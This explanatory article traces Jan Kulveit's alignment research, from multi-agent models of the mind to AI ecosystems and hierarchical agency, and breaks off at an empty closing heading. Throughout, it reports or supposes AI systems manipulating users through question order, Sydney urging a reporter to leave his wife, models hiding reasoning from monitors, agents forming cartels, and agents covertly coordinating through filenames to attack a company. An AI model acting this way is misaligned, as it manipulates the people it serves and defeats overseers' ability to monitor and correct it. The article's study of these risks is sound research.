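# Jan Kulveit on why aligning one AI with one principal is not enough

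## Kulveit's first objection, from 2018: a person is not a single agent

Jan Kulveit is an AI alignment researcher who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague. He first worked in physics, studying phase transitions, networks and complex systems, and was later a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. Since 2018 Kulveit has argued that most researchers define this problem too narrowly.

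The narrow version, called the single-agent framing or single-single alignment, has one AI and one principal, the person or body whose wishes the AI should serve, and leaves out the rest of the world. It usually also assumes that a utility function can represent what the principal wants. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the principal prefers, and an agent that has one chooses the action with the highest expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it had such a function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. If people are like this, alignment has a definite target, which is to find the principal's utility function and build an AI that maximises it.

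Kulveit's first objection was that a person is not a single agent. He made it in December 2018 in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, a public forum where alignment researchers debate. He said he wrote it partly out of annoyance at how much research assumed a unified human mind that roughly optimises a utility function over states of the world. He described his alternative model of the mind as a best guess, said he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience, and trusted the research questions at the end of the essay more than the model. He expected to be right about a weaker claim, that human motivation belongs to some class of systems that utility functions do not naturally describe.

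### A mind made of predictions

The model starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. The brain holds a layered model of the world, with high layers for abstract things ("this is a kitchen") and low layers for edges, sounds and warmth. Each layer predicts what the layer below will register. The mismatch, called the prediction error, travels back up and corrects the model. Active inference extends the theory to action. LessWrong's reference page *Predictive processing* describes it as a generalisation in which perception and action both optimise one quantity, variational free energy. On this view, the brain can remove a prediction error either by revising the prediction or by changing the world until the prediction comes true.

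Wanting has no obvious place in this picture. According to *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind*, a post on a philosophy blog, most people first object that a creature which minimises surprise ought to find a dark room and stay there. Kulveit guessed that evolution built in certain predictions. A subprogram in the brain tracks some variable, "predicts" its desirable state, and signals an error when the actual state falls short, which creates a need to act. The variable may be simple, like hunger, or take a lot of computation to track, like social status. Emotions are part of the same mechanism. When a high layer recognises a lion, for example, the body releases chemicals, and the brain treats the bodily change as another sensory input. On Kulveit's account, this is how genes get a reward signal into the system. The brain has limited energy for all of this, so every subprogram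 uses approximations.

As a result, beliefs and goals cannot be cleanly separated. A subprogram interacts with the world only through layers of modelling, which contain many beliefs. In Kulveit's example, a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring the failure about, because that too reduces prediction error. An AI that inferred wants from behaviour would conclude that the person wants to fail. In situations far from anything the person's model covers, the question of what they "would want" may have no answer, since their values existed only as part of a model that no longer applies.

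A commenter under the essay accepted most of its conclusions but disagreed with the argument for them. The commenter pointed out that there are several ways to extend predictive processing to action, and at least one produces exactly the same planning as an ordinary utility maximiser. The commenter concluded that the theory gives no new reason to think human values are hard to extract. The commenter also doubted that active inference describes human psychology, because people seek out more novelty than they should if they were trying to avoid surprise.

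Kulveit answered by giving a separate credence to each part of his view. He gave 0.95 to predictive processing as an account of perception, 0.6 to active inference as a basic design principle of the brain, and 0.99 to limited computation as a key ingredient. He gave only 0.1 to the idea that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the main theorist of active inference, had fully explained motivation. He gave 0.8 to the bridging hypothesis, that evolution built goal-directed parts into the predictive machinery and that these parts compete. He added that several of the research questions did not need the whole chain; one can worry about how the parts of a mind grow, for instance, without believing in active inference. That is a fair defence of the questions, but it concedes much of the commenter's point, since they then depend on the claim that minds have competing parts and hardly at all on the neuroscience.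 Kulveit has kept to both the claim and the neuroscience. His 2023 paper *Predictive Minds* applies active inference to large language models, and on his forum profile in 2026 he still recommends the 2018 essay as "old but still mostly holds".

### Why the parts need not add up to an agent

Kulveit suggested that utility functions may suit a person's subprograms, or subagents, better than the whole person. The person's behavior is then the outcome of a game among subagents, and such outcomes need not look like anyone's preferences. He illustrated this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Someone who read the results of successive rounds (defect-defect, then cooperate-defect, and so on) as one agent's choices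 would find no well-behaved preferences in them. The "choice" keeps changing although the options stay the same, and whenever both players defect, the supposed agent has picked an outcome that is worse for both of its parts than mutual cooperation. It is always possible to construct a utility function over whole histories that fits the results afterward, but that function would not predict the next round or give an AI a goal to pursue.

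Kulveit did not think people are always this incoherent. A person resembles a utility maximiser when one subagent is in charge, as tends to happen in narrow tasks, or when the subagents bargain or trade their way to a joint position, though the bargain may not last. The worst cases occur when the subagents are stuck in a non-cooperative equilibrium, where none can gain by changing course alone. He also used this distinction to answer friends who thought treating humans as unified agents was good enough in practice. People are fairly consistent when they exchange stocks for money, but when they trade off money, free time and friendship, they accept very different rates on different occasions, and a clever counterparty can exploit the inconsistency.

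AIs may not be single agents either. Shard theory holds that training by reward produces many partial, context-bound values, called "shards", instead of one goal. In 2022 one of its proponents wrote to Kulveit's group that inner conflict is how sophisticated learning systems in general work, not just humans. Kulveit replied under the group's announcement that shards were basically the subagents of his 2018 essay.

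### Four meanings of "aligned with a human"

If a person is a collection of parts plus some way of making decisions among them, "aligned with this person" is ambiguous. Kulveit's essay distinguishes four meanings, each of which has its own problems.

1. The AI follows what the person's mind puts out, and asks nothing. Proposals that rest on human approval are of this sort. Only the result of the inner bargaining counts, so a part that lost has no voice.
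2. The AI follows what the mind puts out and also asks questions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a human's goals while the two act together, works this way. Different questions give different parts a say, so the answers can be quite arbitrary and the AI has great power to manipulate.
3. The AI follows the whole system, including the process by which the parts reach decisions. A large neural network that learns from masses of human data to predict what the person would want might do this. But a model that detailed might itself be somebody who can suffer. And if developers give the modelled mind more computing power, some parts may grow faster than others, or the balance may shift even when all grow equally.
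4. The AI is aligned if it is trying to do what the human wants it to do. This hands the puzzle to the AI. It may settle on one part of the mind in a self-consistent way, with no guarantee that only one such resting point exists, and Kulveit could not see how anyone would check that a system had the property.

The manipulation that Kulveit feared under questioning does not require lying, as an example that is not his own can illustrate. A person has a free evening and could work, see friends or sleep. Three parts of the person each rank these options, and the person chooses between any two by majority vote among the parts.

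| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | work | friends | sleep |
| Sociability | friends | sleep | work |
| Tiredness | sleep | work | friends |

Work beats friends by two votes to one, friends beat sleep by two to one, and sleep beats work by two to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give work a higher number than friends, friends a higher number than sleep, and sleep a higher number than work. Suppose an assistant asks the person to choose between two options, then between the winner and the remaining option. If it first asks "work or friends?", work wins and then loses to sleep. If it first asks "friends or sleep?", the final winner is work, and if it first asks "sleep or work?", the final winner is friends. The option left out of the first question always wins, so the assistant's choice of first question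 determines how the person spends the evening, even though the person answers every question honestly.

Kulveit noted that an AI that never asks anything can have the same power if it gets feedback on what it does, because it can act so as to provoke a reaction from one part of the person. His main worry here was about iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for reaching very capable AI in small safe steps. In each cycle, a human works with AI assistants, and developers train a new AI to imitate the team. Kulveit granted that the scheme can preserve almost any property if each step preserves it. But approval is the easiest property to preserve, and the result may be a superhuman system that optimises for getting approval by manipulation. Kulveit thought that if the process starts from a bundle of conflicting values, it can end in arbitrary places, some of them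 very bad. He later recalled that he and Christiano had discussed this and disagreed.

### The part of the mind that talks

Many alignment proposals deal only with the part of a person that answers questions and gives reasons. Psychologists sometimes compare this conscious, narrating part to a rider, and the rest of the person to the elephant it rides. Kulveit suspected that the rider spends much of its effort tracking social rules, explaining the person's conduct to others, and simulating what they think. An AI that learned values from the rider alone might end up serving social norms and the interests of "memeplexes", clusters of ideas that persist because they spread well from mind to mind. From the standpoint of such ideas, he wrote, "humans are just a substrate, and not necessarily the best one". An AI that learned these ideas and ran them at superhuman speed could set off an evolutionary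 process that nobody could predict.

He labelled that last step speculative, and in 2018 its only support was the argument itself. He returned to it years later, when AI systems had begun to pass ideas on. A weaker version of the point is easier to accept, which is that what a person wants is often mostly to want things compatible with what others want. If five people live closely together, much of what the first does depends on constantly simulating the other four, so an AI that watches only the first has to see through several layers of simulation to find any values underneath. Watching all five might be easier. Kulveit therefore proposed research on learning from groups and on "inverse game theory", which would infer the aims of several players from their interactions, whereas the standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the aims of one.

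### From the essay to the self-unalignment problem

In 2022 Kulveit and Gavin Leech put the idea into a toy model when they announced the Prague group. The principal, H, consists of parts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ with different wants, a world model that the parts share, and an aggregation rule Σ that turns their wants into action. An alignment procedure *f* takes H and yields an AI, A = *f*(H). In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) then asked whether alignment, as a given proposal defines it, is reflexive, meaning that H is aligned with H. If not, the principal is self-unaligned, and "what H wants" could mean what Σ outputs, what the separate parts want, or what some better rule would output, one that never chooses an option when another would please one part more and no part less. In the example of the free evening, none of these identifies a single option, because the majority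 rule produces a cycle, the parts want three different things, and the better rule allows all three options.

The 2022 announcement also includes a warning that, on some definitions of alignment, an apparently successful AI would acquire a reason to make its principal more self-aligned. A person with one steady set of wishes is easier to satisfy than a divided one, so if success means satisfying the person, the AI gains by removing the division. Kulveit had already asked in 2018 what happens to a mind of many parts under pressure to behave consistently. One possibility he named was that a single part takes control and "wipes out the opposition", which from the outside would look like a satisfied user.

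*The self-unalignment problem* illustrates this with an AI assistant. Somebody asks it for help to be more productive at work. The assistant reasons that friends, family, sport and art compete with work for attention, and that the person would work more if they stopped caring about them. Here the assistant is aligned only with the output of Σ, which is all the request expresses. Alignment with the parts goes wrong in the opposite direction. Somebody asks for a nice holiday destination for two. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that they stay with their partner only because they fear living alone, and books a horrible place to hasten the break-up. A system that learns to represent the whole person, parts and rule together, is not guaranteed to avoid either danger. As it grows more capable, its behaviour may depend more on which values were easy to represent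 than on what the person originally wanted.

The commenter who disliked predictive processing had argued that it would be good news if a mind were a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, because aligning with a collection is "not too hard" once one finds a reasonable way to divide utility fairly. The 2023 post considers this kind of solution and concludes that it only restates the difficulty. Nobody knows how the parts will develop when they get more computing power to bargain with, or whether the old balance between them should survive. Social choice theory, the mathematics of combining preferences, mostly assumes that everyone shares one model of the world, and the post's authors knew of no work in it that dealt adequately with limited computation or changing preferences.

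A theorem of Andrew Critch shows what can happen when the parts hold different beliefs. Suppose two players agree on a policy for a machine, and no other policy would serve one of them better without serving the other worse. Over time, the machine must then favour the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes. In effect, the policy multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player gave to what happened. If two parts begin with equal weight, and one gives probability 0.8 to each event that occurs while the other gives it 0.4, the better forecaster counts eight times as much after three events. Kulveit and rosehadshar called this a partial solution and "somewhat cruel", because a part whose values take little computation has more resources left for forecasting, and so gains weight while parts with complicated values lose it. Most of the difficulty is therefore in meeting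 the commenter's condition that there be a reasonable way to divide.

Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that Kulveit and rosehadshar worried too much about processes that could have many different outcomes. He agreed that there are many ways to resolve a person's conflicts, but wrote that plenty of them are good and that a reasoning process people trust by their own standards will reach a fine outcome. Kulveit replied that he was worried about processes whose workings nobody understands. He would trust humans who deliberated in isolation for thousands of years, but not a series of ever stronger GPT models that deliberated and then decided how to train their successors. Steiner conceded the point.

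Another commenter, avturchin, proposed dropping human values and building AI that does what it is told and causes no damage. Kulveit answered that "do what I said" still means alignment with the output of the aggregation rule. A ban on damage, if read strictly, forbids nearly every action, and a strong learner will work out what led the person to say the words anyway.

Kulveit and rosehadshar used Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that in 2023 declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife, to show how loose the notion of alignment can become. Most people saw this as plain misalignment, though the reporter presumably wanted a shocking story, and he got one. Part of Microsoft wanted attention, and part of it feared bad publicity. Kulveit and rosehadshar argued that nearly anything Sydney did would count as aligned under some unstated definition. They did not claim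 that it was well aligned.

Kulveit and rosehadshar traced the neglect of the problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research. Researchers in the tradition he began try to solve alignment for an AI of any power, while leaving out nearly all information about the principal. Kulveit and rosehadshar thought this was a bad plan because the AIs already in use have to deal with people with inner conflicts, and powerful AIs will mostly be developed from these. Vladimir Nesov responded by quoting a defense of the tradition, according to which the first sufficiently advanced AI should carry out only the least dangerous plan that stops later AIs from destroying the world. An AI with such a limited job needs to know little about anyone's inner conflicts, so self-unalignment could wait. That answer works only if the first AI gets far enough ahead of everything else to do the job.

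## From one powerful AI to many: AI ecosystems and the dispute with Yudkowsky, 2020–2023

Alignment researchers already disagreed in 2018 about whether any one AI would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky and the researchers around him mostly expected one system to outgrow everything else. Many of them worked on agent foundations, mathematical research on what an ideal or very powerful agent is and how to make one safe. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), instead pictured advanced AI as a growing system of specialised services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). One service translates, another designs circuits, and others build new services. Together they can do what a superintelligent agent could do, even if no such agent exists.

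In late 2018 researchers from FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches methods of reasoning, met at a retreat to argue about the two pictures. Drexler and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI were at the centre of the discussion. The participants used a method called double crux, in which people look for the underlying belief that explains their disagreement. Kulveit spent two years trying to write up one idea from the retreat clearly. In October 2020 he gave up and published the text as it was, hoping somebody else would explain it better. *Box inversion hypothesis* (Kulveit 2020) proposed that the two camps were looking at much the same problems from opposite sides.

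### Turning the box inside out

In the agent foundations picture, a powerful AI sits in a box that people fear will burst. In the CAIS picture, humanity is in the box, surrounded by AI services, and the fear is that the box will be crushed. Kulveit compared the step from the first picture to the second with circle inversion, a geometrical operation that swaps the inside and outside of a circle. If the circle has radius *r*, a point at distance *d* from the centre moves along the same ray to distance *r*²/*d*, so with a radius of 1, a point at distance 0.5 moves to 2. Shapes change size and place, but curves that crossed still cross. Kulveit claimed that most safety problems in one picture have a counterpart in the other, which may look very different but shares some of the same structure, and that some solutions would carry over.

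The first pair concerns goals that nobody intended. Training an AI is a search for a system that scores well. If the search is imperfect, some part of the AI may exploit the imperfection to gain influence, then use that influence to exploit it further. The AI then contains a second optimiser with its own goal, which researchers used to call a demon. The counterpart outside the AI is a moloch, a pattern that emerges from competition and behaves as if it had goals that none of the participants chose. *Box inversion revisited* (Kulveit, 2023), a clearer restatement from November of that year, uses research funding as an example. A funder searches for good projects by reading applications, and scientists improve their odds by spending more time on applications than their rivals do. The rivals do the same, so everyone loses research time and nobody gets more money. Any scientist who stops competing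 this way loses to those who continue.

A small moloch of this kind appeared in an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran on its Claude models and reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

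The second pair concerns concepts. An AI that thinks in concepts people do not share will be hard to steer, and instructions in human terms may stop making sense in new situations. CAIS has the same problem with its catalogue of service types, since safety depends partly on recognising a dangerous service when somebody orders one. Kulveit's real-life example was the European Union's AI Act, whose drafters spent years sorting AI by application. Then ChatGPT showed that a model trained only to predict the next word could gain dangerous abilities in many fields, and that ability grew with the size of the training run, which the Act's categories did not track. He also asked whether a government that wanted to stop a rogue state from building advanced AI should monitor designs for ferrofluidic vacuum rotary feedthroughs (components that pass rotation into a vacuum chamber), a question few regulators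 could answer.

The third pair is the hardest. Corrigibility is an AI's acceptance of correction by people. Almost any training for competence pushes an AI towards planning, arithmetic and a good model of the world, but nothing pushes it as broadly towards doing what humans want. Developers have to select for that separately, and it has to survive as the AI grows stronger. The main hope is that a corrigible AI would make sure its successors are corrigible too. In CAIS the corresponding task falls to security services, which must stop anyone from ordering the destruction of the world and must protect the people in the box. Kulveit saw that other services may overpower them, that they may turn into a dictatorship that forces or manipulates people into approving of whatever happens, or that they may evolve into something nobody can understand. He heard the same fears in ordinary politics, where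 people who call for treaties want security services and people who want AI freely distributed are afraid of the dictatorship.

Kulveit wrote in 2023 that he had no satisfying formalisation of the mapping, only the intuition that the boundary around a system is what matters and that the exact structure inside may matter less. The 2020 text had already described the mapping as partial and acknowledged that the paired problems differ in some respects. A commenter asked which features of the geometry were supposed to carry over, since circle inversion distorts distances and does not map the centre of the circle to any point. Neither version gives an example of a solution that somebody found in one picture and then used in the other. Kulveit reported that GPT-4 could produce new pairs once it had seen his, though he had picked the best of about ten. This may mean that the pattern is real, or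 that loose analogies are easy to extend.

The hypothesis still changed what Kulveit worried about. In October 2023 he guessed that most of the existential risk nobody was reducing lay in the ecosystem versions of the problems, though he was fairly optimistic that known techniques could get a roughly human-level AI almost aligned with the company developing it. His worry about the long run rested on an economic example. Labour receives about 60% of GDP in developed countries, and he took this as a sign that the economy serves people reasonably well, because they have the economic power to make it do so. He asked what would happen if that share fell a hundredfold, to 0.6%. The example leaves out who would own the machines and whether governments would tax them, and much would depend on both. Kulveit and others later built on this in a longer argument called gradual disempowerment.

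### Many interfaces

Between the two versions, in June 2022, Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague. The group started from the idea of an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such interfaces exist between a developer and its AI, a government and the developer, a government and its citizens, and one state and another. Researchers usually study one interface and leave out the rest. For instance, they might work on aligning the first powerful AI with its creators and assume that this AI will then solve the political problems. That is reasonable if problems at different interfaces hardly affect one another, but the group thought strong effects quite likely.

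It gave two examples but left the links for the reader to infer. The first was a proposal to develop and govern AI that does not lie. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a lie, and a government that controlled that decision would control much of public debate. The second was a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people. Its developer might align it perfectly with a customer, who could then use it to win elections or to change what regulators think of AI.

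The group also wanted to study AI ecosystems, in which many systems differ in power and purpose and none can take over the whole. It planned to look for molochs and for the shapes that competition pushes such ecosystems towards. Unlike Drexler's services, the systems in an ecosystem may well be agents.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky called this "a simply bad paradigm" in a reply to the announcement. In his view, the interface between developers and one AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other, and different in kind. The developers have to build something very smart that does not kill everyone, and they will probably build it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. He did not see anyone with a reasonable plan for doing this.

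He also argued that skill at the other interfaces does not transfer to the technical problem. He called stopping a laboratory's employees from selling its code to China a horrible security problem, but solving it would not teach anyone how to make the AI safe. Governments do not understand what is going on, and he thought trying to bring the major ones on board was unrealistic. Even if it were possible, it would take skills mostly unrelated to the technical work. He suspected that the diagram of interfaces came from people who cannot make progress on the technical problem, move to something that looks easier, such as cooperation inside a laboratory or papers on governance, and then draw a picture that connects it to the hard problem. He did not object to governance work as such, since someone who understood that it cannot succeed without a technical solution might still leave the world better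 placed to use one if one turned up.

If Yudkowsky is right about how hard the technical problem is, a percentage point gained there raises the chance of survival far more than one gained on the political problems. A calculation with illustrative numbers, which are not Yudkowsky's, shows this. Suppose people survive only if they solve both the technical problem, which has a 1% chance, and the political problems, which have a 40% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of survival is 0.4%. One more percentage point on the technical side doubles it to 0.8%, while one more on the political side raises it only to 0.41%. But the Prague group denied that the two are independent. If political work gives researchers more time, or brings many more people to the technical problem, it also raises the 1%.

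### Kulveit's answer

Kulveit tried to name the intuitions behind these points instead of going through them one by one. The main one was about continuity. He wrote that Yudkowsky imagines a sharp boundary between systems too weak to help with alignment and systems that are strong enough to help but kill you by default. Kulveit thought that reality is mostly continuous and that jumps often come with some warning. In his view, people could slow down in time if they had good enough oversight and tools for looking inside AIs.

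Kulveit argued that the world would already be strange before the most dangerous systems arrived, so it made little sense to plan for governments much like today's. He also argued that nobody would gain a decisive advantage in a continuous takeoff, where capability rises without sudden jumps. The strongest AI would remain much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back if the AI tried to take over. He therefore considered it implausible and dangerous to plan on one team's aligned AI taking charge and stopping all the others. People would need what he called ecosystem alignment, including coordination to prevent superintelligent, unbounded agents from forming. He thought this would benefit from good mathematics, as nuclear deterrence had.

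Kulveit conceded that Yudkowsky's way of thinking was excellent for noticing problems, and that he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he shared it. But he said that following Yudkowsky too closely was probably doing harm, since Yudkowsky had spent decades approaching the problem this way and saw no promising route to a solution. He did not expect evidence to settle the dispute, because intuitions about continuity come from a lifetime of technical thinking and clever people can fit new facts to either view.

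Two commenters doubted that he had found the crux. One pointed out that he had put several assumptions under one label, and saw no reason why they should be true or false together:

1. Models that behave very differently are far apart in the space of possible models.
2. Takeoff will be slow.
3. Developers can build models too weak to threaten everyone's existence but strong enough to help with alignment.

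The other commenter had reacted much as Yudkowsky had, and did not think that continuity or a strange world beforehand was the crux. Kulveit replied with questions that might lead to one. If AIs inside companies do much of the alignment work, and all of society cares about the result, won't the rest of the world try to influence it? Does it make no difference to the technical problem whether 300 people work on it or 30,000? These questions are more relevant than the appeal to continuity because they directly concern whether the interfaces are independent. A further commenter defended the diagram on other grounds, writing that nobody really knows what the goal of alignment is and that looking at many interfaces may reveal more of what people would count as success.

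### The dispute in the light of 2026

Some of the three assumptions have held up better than others. Takeoff has not been slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

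Fast growth can be smooth and still give somebody a decisive advantage. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four months. A developer six months ahead of its rivals then has models that can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long, and a developer a year ahead can handle tasks eight times as long. If the doubling took a year, a six-month lead would mean tasks only 1.4 times as long. Kulveit's inference from continuity to "no one gets a decisive advantage" therefore also requires that growth be slow or that leads stay short.

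Growth may also speed up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with AI that helps to develop AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AIs are doing the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

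The gap between the leading companies and everyone else matters just as much. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who told her that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. If they do, the rest of the world will have to defend itself with weaker AI. There are at least two such companies, so no single system is alone in front, but this ecosystem is much smaller than the one the Prague group had in mind.

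The same report supports Yudkowsky's view of how difficult the developer's own interface is. Researchers have not found technical means of controlling the most advanced models, and some of these models hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. This weakens Kulveit's 2023 optimism about roughly human-level systems, which developers now have or nearly have. But the report also supports his claim that the interfaces interact. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and how long researchers get to work on control depends on what happens between a company's staff, managers and investors.

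Evidence on the other two assumptions is thinner. One experiment bears on the third. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, the task of writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents had 47 lemmas from an earlier proof and no human direction, and they finished in 28.7 hours. They had no internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran. Strong models can evidently do hard intellectual work under control, although proofs are easier to check than alignment research. The first assumption looks doubtful. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), reports that Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business, and that this stopped when Anthropic left out certain parts of the training. A fairly small change in training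 can apparently produce very different conduct, though nobody measured how much the models differed.

### Groups of agents

A thousand copies of one model fit neither picture well. They have one owner and one set of weights, yet they divide up work and influence one another. In 2023, Kulveit remarked that the human notion of an individual does not seem to carry over to AI systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had secretly coordinated during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anderson, the agents used filenames as a hidden message board to share exploits, and reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test. This was a failure at Yudkowsky's interface, between a developer and its AI, but testing one agent at a time would not have shown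 how the behaviour spread.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name. In another, competing agents set prices that matched to the penny, even after the experimenters had removed every direct channel between them. Kulveit expects the rest of the world to resist a takeover, but if much of that world runs on a few models, shared mistakes could make its defences fail all at once.

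Kulveit co-authored *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. It distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, including selection pressures and the emergence of agency in the group itself. Anderson regards the incidents of 2026 as examples of the risks described in the report.

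Several writers have since proposed ways to govern such groups. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want people to design markets for AI agents deliberately, with auctions to share out resources, before such markets emerge by accident and spill over into the human economy. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) call for investing as much in the conditions under which agents meet as in aligning each model. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would prefer several institutions with different powers, which might also guard against the dictatorship Kulveit feared from security services.

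## Agents made of other agents: the search for a theory, 2022–2026

A group of agents can itself act like an agent. A company, for example, has plans and rivals, while its employees have plans of their own. Kulveit calls such a group a superagent, its members subagents, and the relation between them hierarchical agency. In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group described the lack of a mathematical theory of this relation as one of the critical bottlenecks for alignment. Kulveit has since said that the search for such a theory is the most ambitious direction he has worked on in recent years.

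### What game theory leaves out

Game theory mostly describes agents at the same level, such as two companies competing on price or two employees seeking the same promotion. The Prague group called this horizontal game theory and wanted a vertical counterpart to describe relations between a company and its staff.

Suppose a company wants its sales team to pass customers on to other departments, but the team wants to keep them. Both are superagents, since both consist of employees, and they compete for the loyalty of the salespeople. Game theory can treat them as two players, but this leaves out that the team is part of the company.

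A harder case is a company that hires graduates straight from university, houses them, fills their evenings and teaches them to measure their worth by its success. After a few years the company acts more decisively than before, but its employees make hardly any decisions of their own. Kulveit discussed a similar case, a cult, with Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). He pointed out that the problem does not show up in utility functions, because the members now want what the superagent wants and would approve of their situation if asked. Kulveit would like a mathematical language that can express what they have lost. It should also cover the opposite failure, in which the parts take so much agency that the whole falls apart, and the good case, in which both levels gain, as in a family that works well.

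### A test for superagents and three requirements

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a November 2024 dialogue with Anthropic's model Claude, Kulveit set out what he was looking for. His attempts at an ordinary introduction had never got beyond drafts, so he asked Claude to play a curious interviewer and explained the idea to it.

His test for a superagent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. One can use the laws of physics, or what the system was designed for, or the beliefs and goals that one ascribes to it. Kulveit counts something as an agent if the description by beliefs and goals is short and predicts well. "The company wants to enter the Japanese market" passes, because it explains hundreds of decisions at once. A crowd in a shopping centre probably fails, since nothing is gained by giving it a goal. Kulveit admitted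 that he had no satisfactory account of what makes the difference between the two. He was interested in systems that pass the test on at least two levels, and he wanted a theory of them to meet three requirements:

1. The objects at every level are of the same type. If employees are agents, the company must be an agent too, and so must a federation of companies.
2. The theory can express real situations, including conflicts between levels and a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.
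3. The objects represent goals and beliefs, including goals about other levels, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees.

Social choice theory fails the first requirement. It starts with employees who vote and ends with a decision or a contract, which is not an agent. It also works in one direction only, from the parts to the whole. Markets do better, because traders set the price and the price in turn moves the traders. Filan mentioned a model of this kind by Caspar Oesterheld, in which many small agents inside one mind bid for control of the next action. Kulveit thought such models allowed too few kinds of interaction. Colleagues also advise one another, make private deals and sabotage projects, and in a pure market the parts with little computing power may simply lose out. (Filan noted that Oesterheld's model gives every bidder some money, so that even an unlucky one can eventually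 bid again.)

Cartesian Frames, by Scott Garrabrant, represents an agent as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each possible environment, and the resulting world in each cell. One can redraw the boundary between agent and environment, which is useful when agents contain other agents. But the table contains only options and outcomes, so it cannot represent what a company wants its employees to want.

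Active inference attracts Kulveit because it represents nearly everything as beliefs. A goal is a prediction that the agent acts to make true. The company's wish for loyalty would then be a prediction about its employees, the employees would have predictions about the company, and both would be the same type of object. In the versions closest to neuroscience, the layers also influence each other. In the interview, Kulveit called active inference a more hopeful starting point than other mathematics, but added, "I would not claim we are there yet."

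### What the theory would be for

Kulveit compares the current understanding of hierarchical agency to the understanding of conflict before game theory. Generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about threats and cooperation, but they had no shared concepts until John von Neumann and others supplied the mathematics. Kulveit expects a theory of hierarchical agency to be similarly useful in many areas, and the application he returns to most often is understanding how values change over time.

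People often revise their own motives. An adult drops some childhood wishes as foolish, and some people suppress large parts of themselves in what Kulveit calls an internal dictatorship. An AI that has learned conflicting goals, such as being helpful and being harmless, may do something similar, particularly if it prepares data for its own further training. As it grows more capable, some of its goals may start to look foolish to it. Kulveit wants a way to specify which revisions are fair. He described a formal version of kindness, in which the superagent treats its subagents well, as a kind of holy grail. For the company, this would distinguish training that gives employees more choices from training that leaves them unable to want anything else.

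The best-known earlier proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit asked Filan what its equations looked like, and they agreed it has none.

One commenter under the dialogue worried that alignment researchers rely too much on mathematics, since economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining many partial tools. Kulveit replied by comparing two ways to train a model. A developer can minimise a precisely defined distance between two probability distributions, or have a second model give rewards whenever it rates what it reads as "less surprising". The second method depends on how the grading model applies the word "surprising", and hard training would probably exploit flaws in its ratings. He thought that current methods of this sort work mainly because developers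 apply them lightly. The argument favours a formal definition of fair change, but only if somebody can find one that captures what people mean by fairness, since hard training on a precise but wrong formula would fail too.

### Objections to the search

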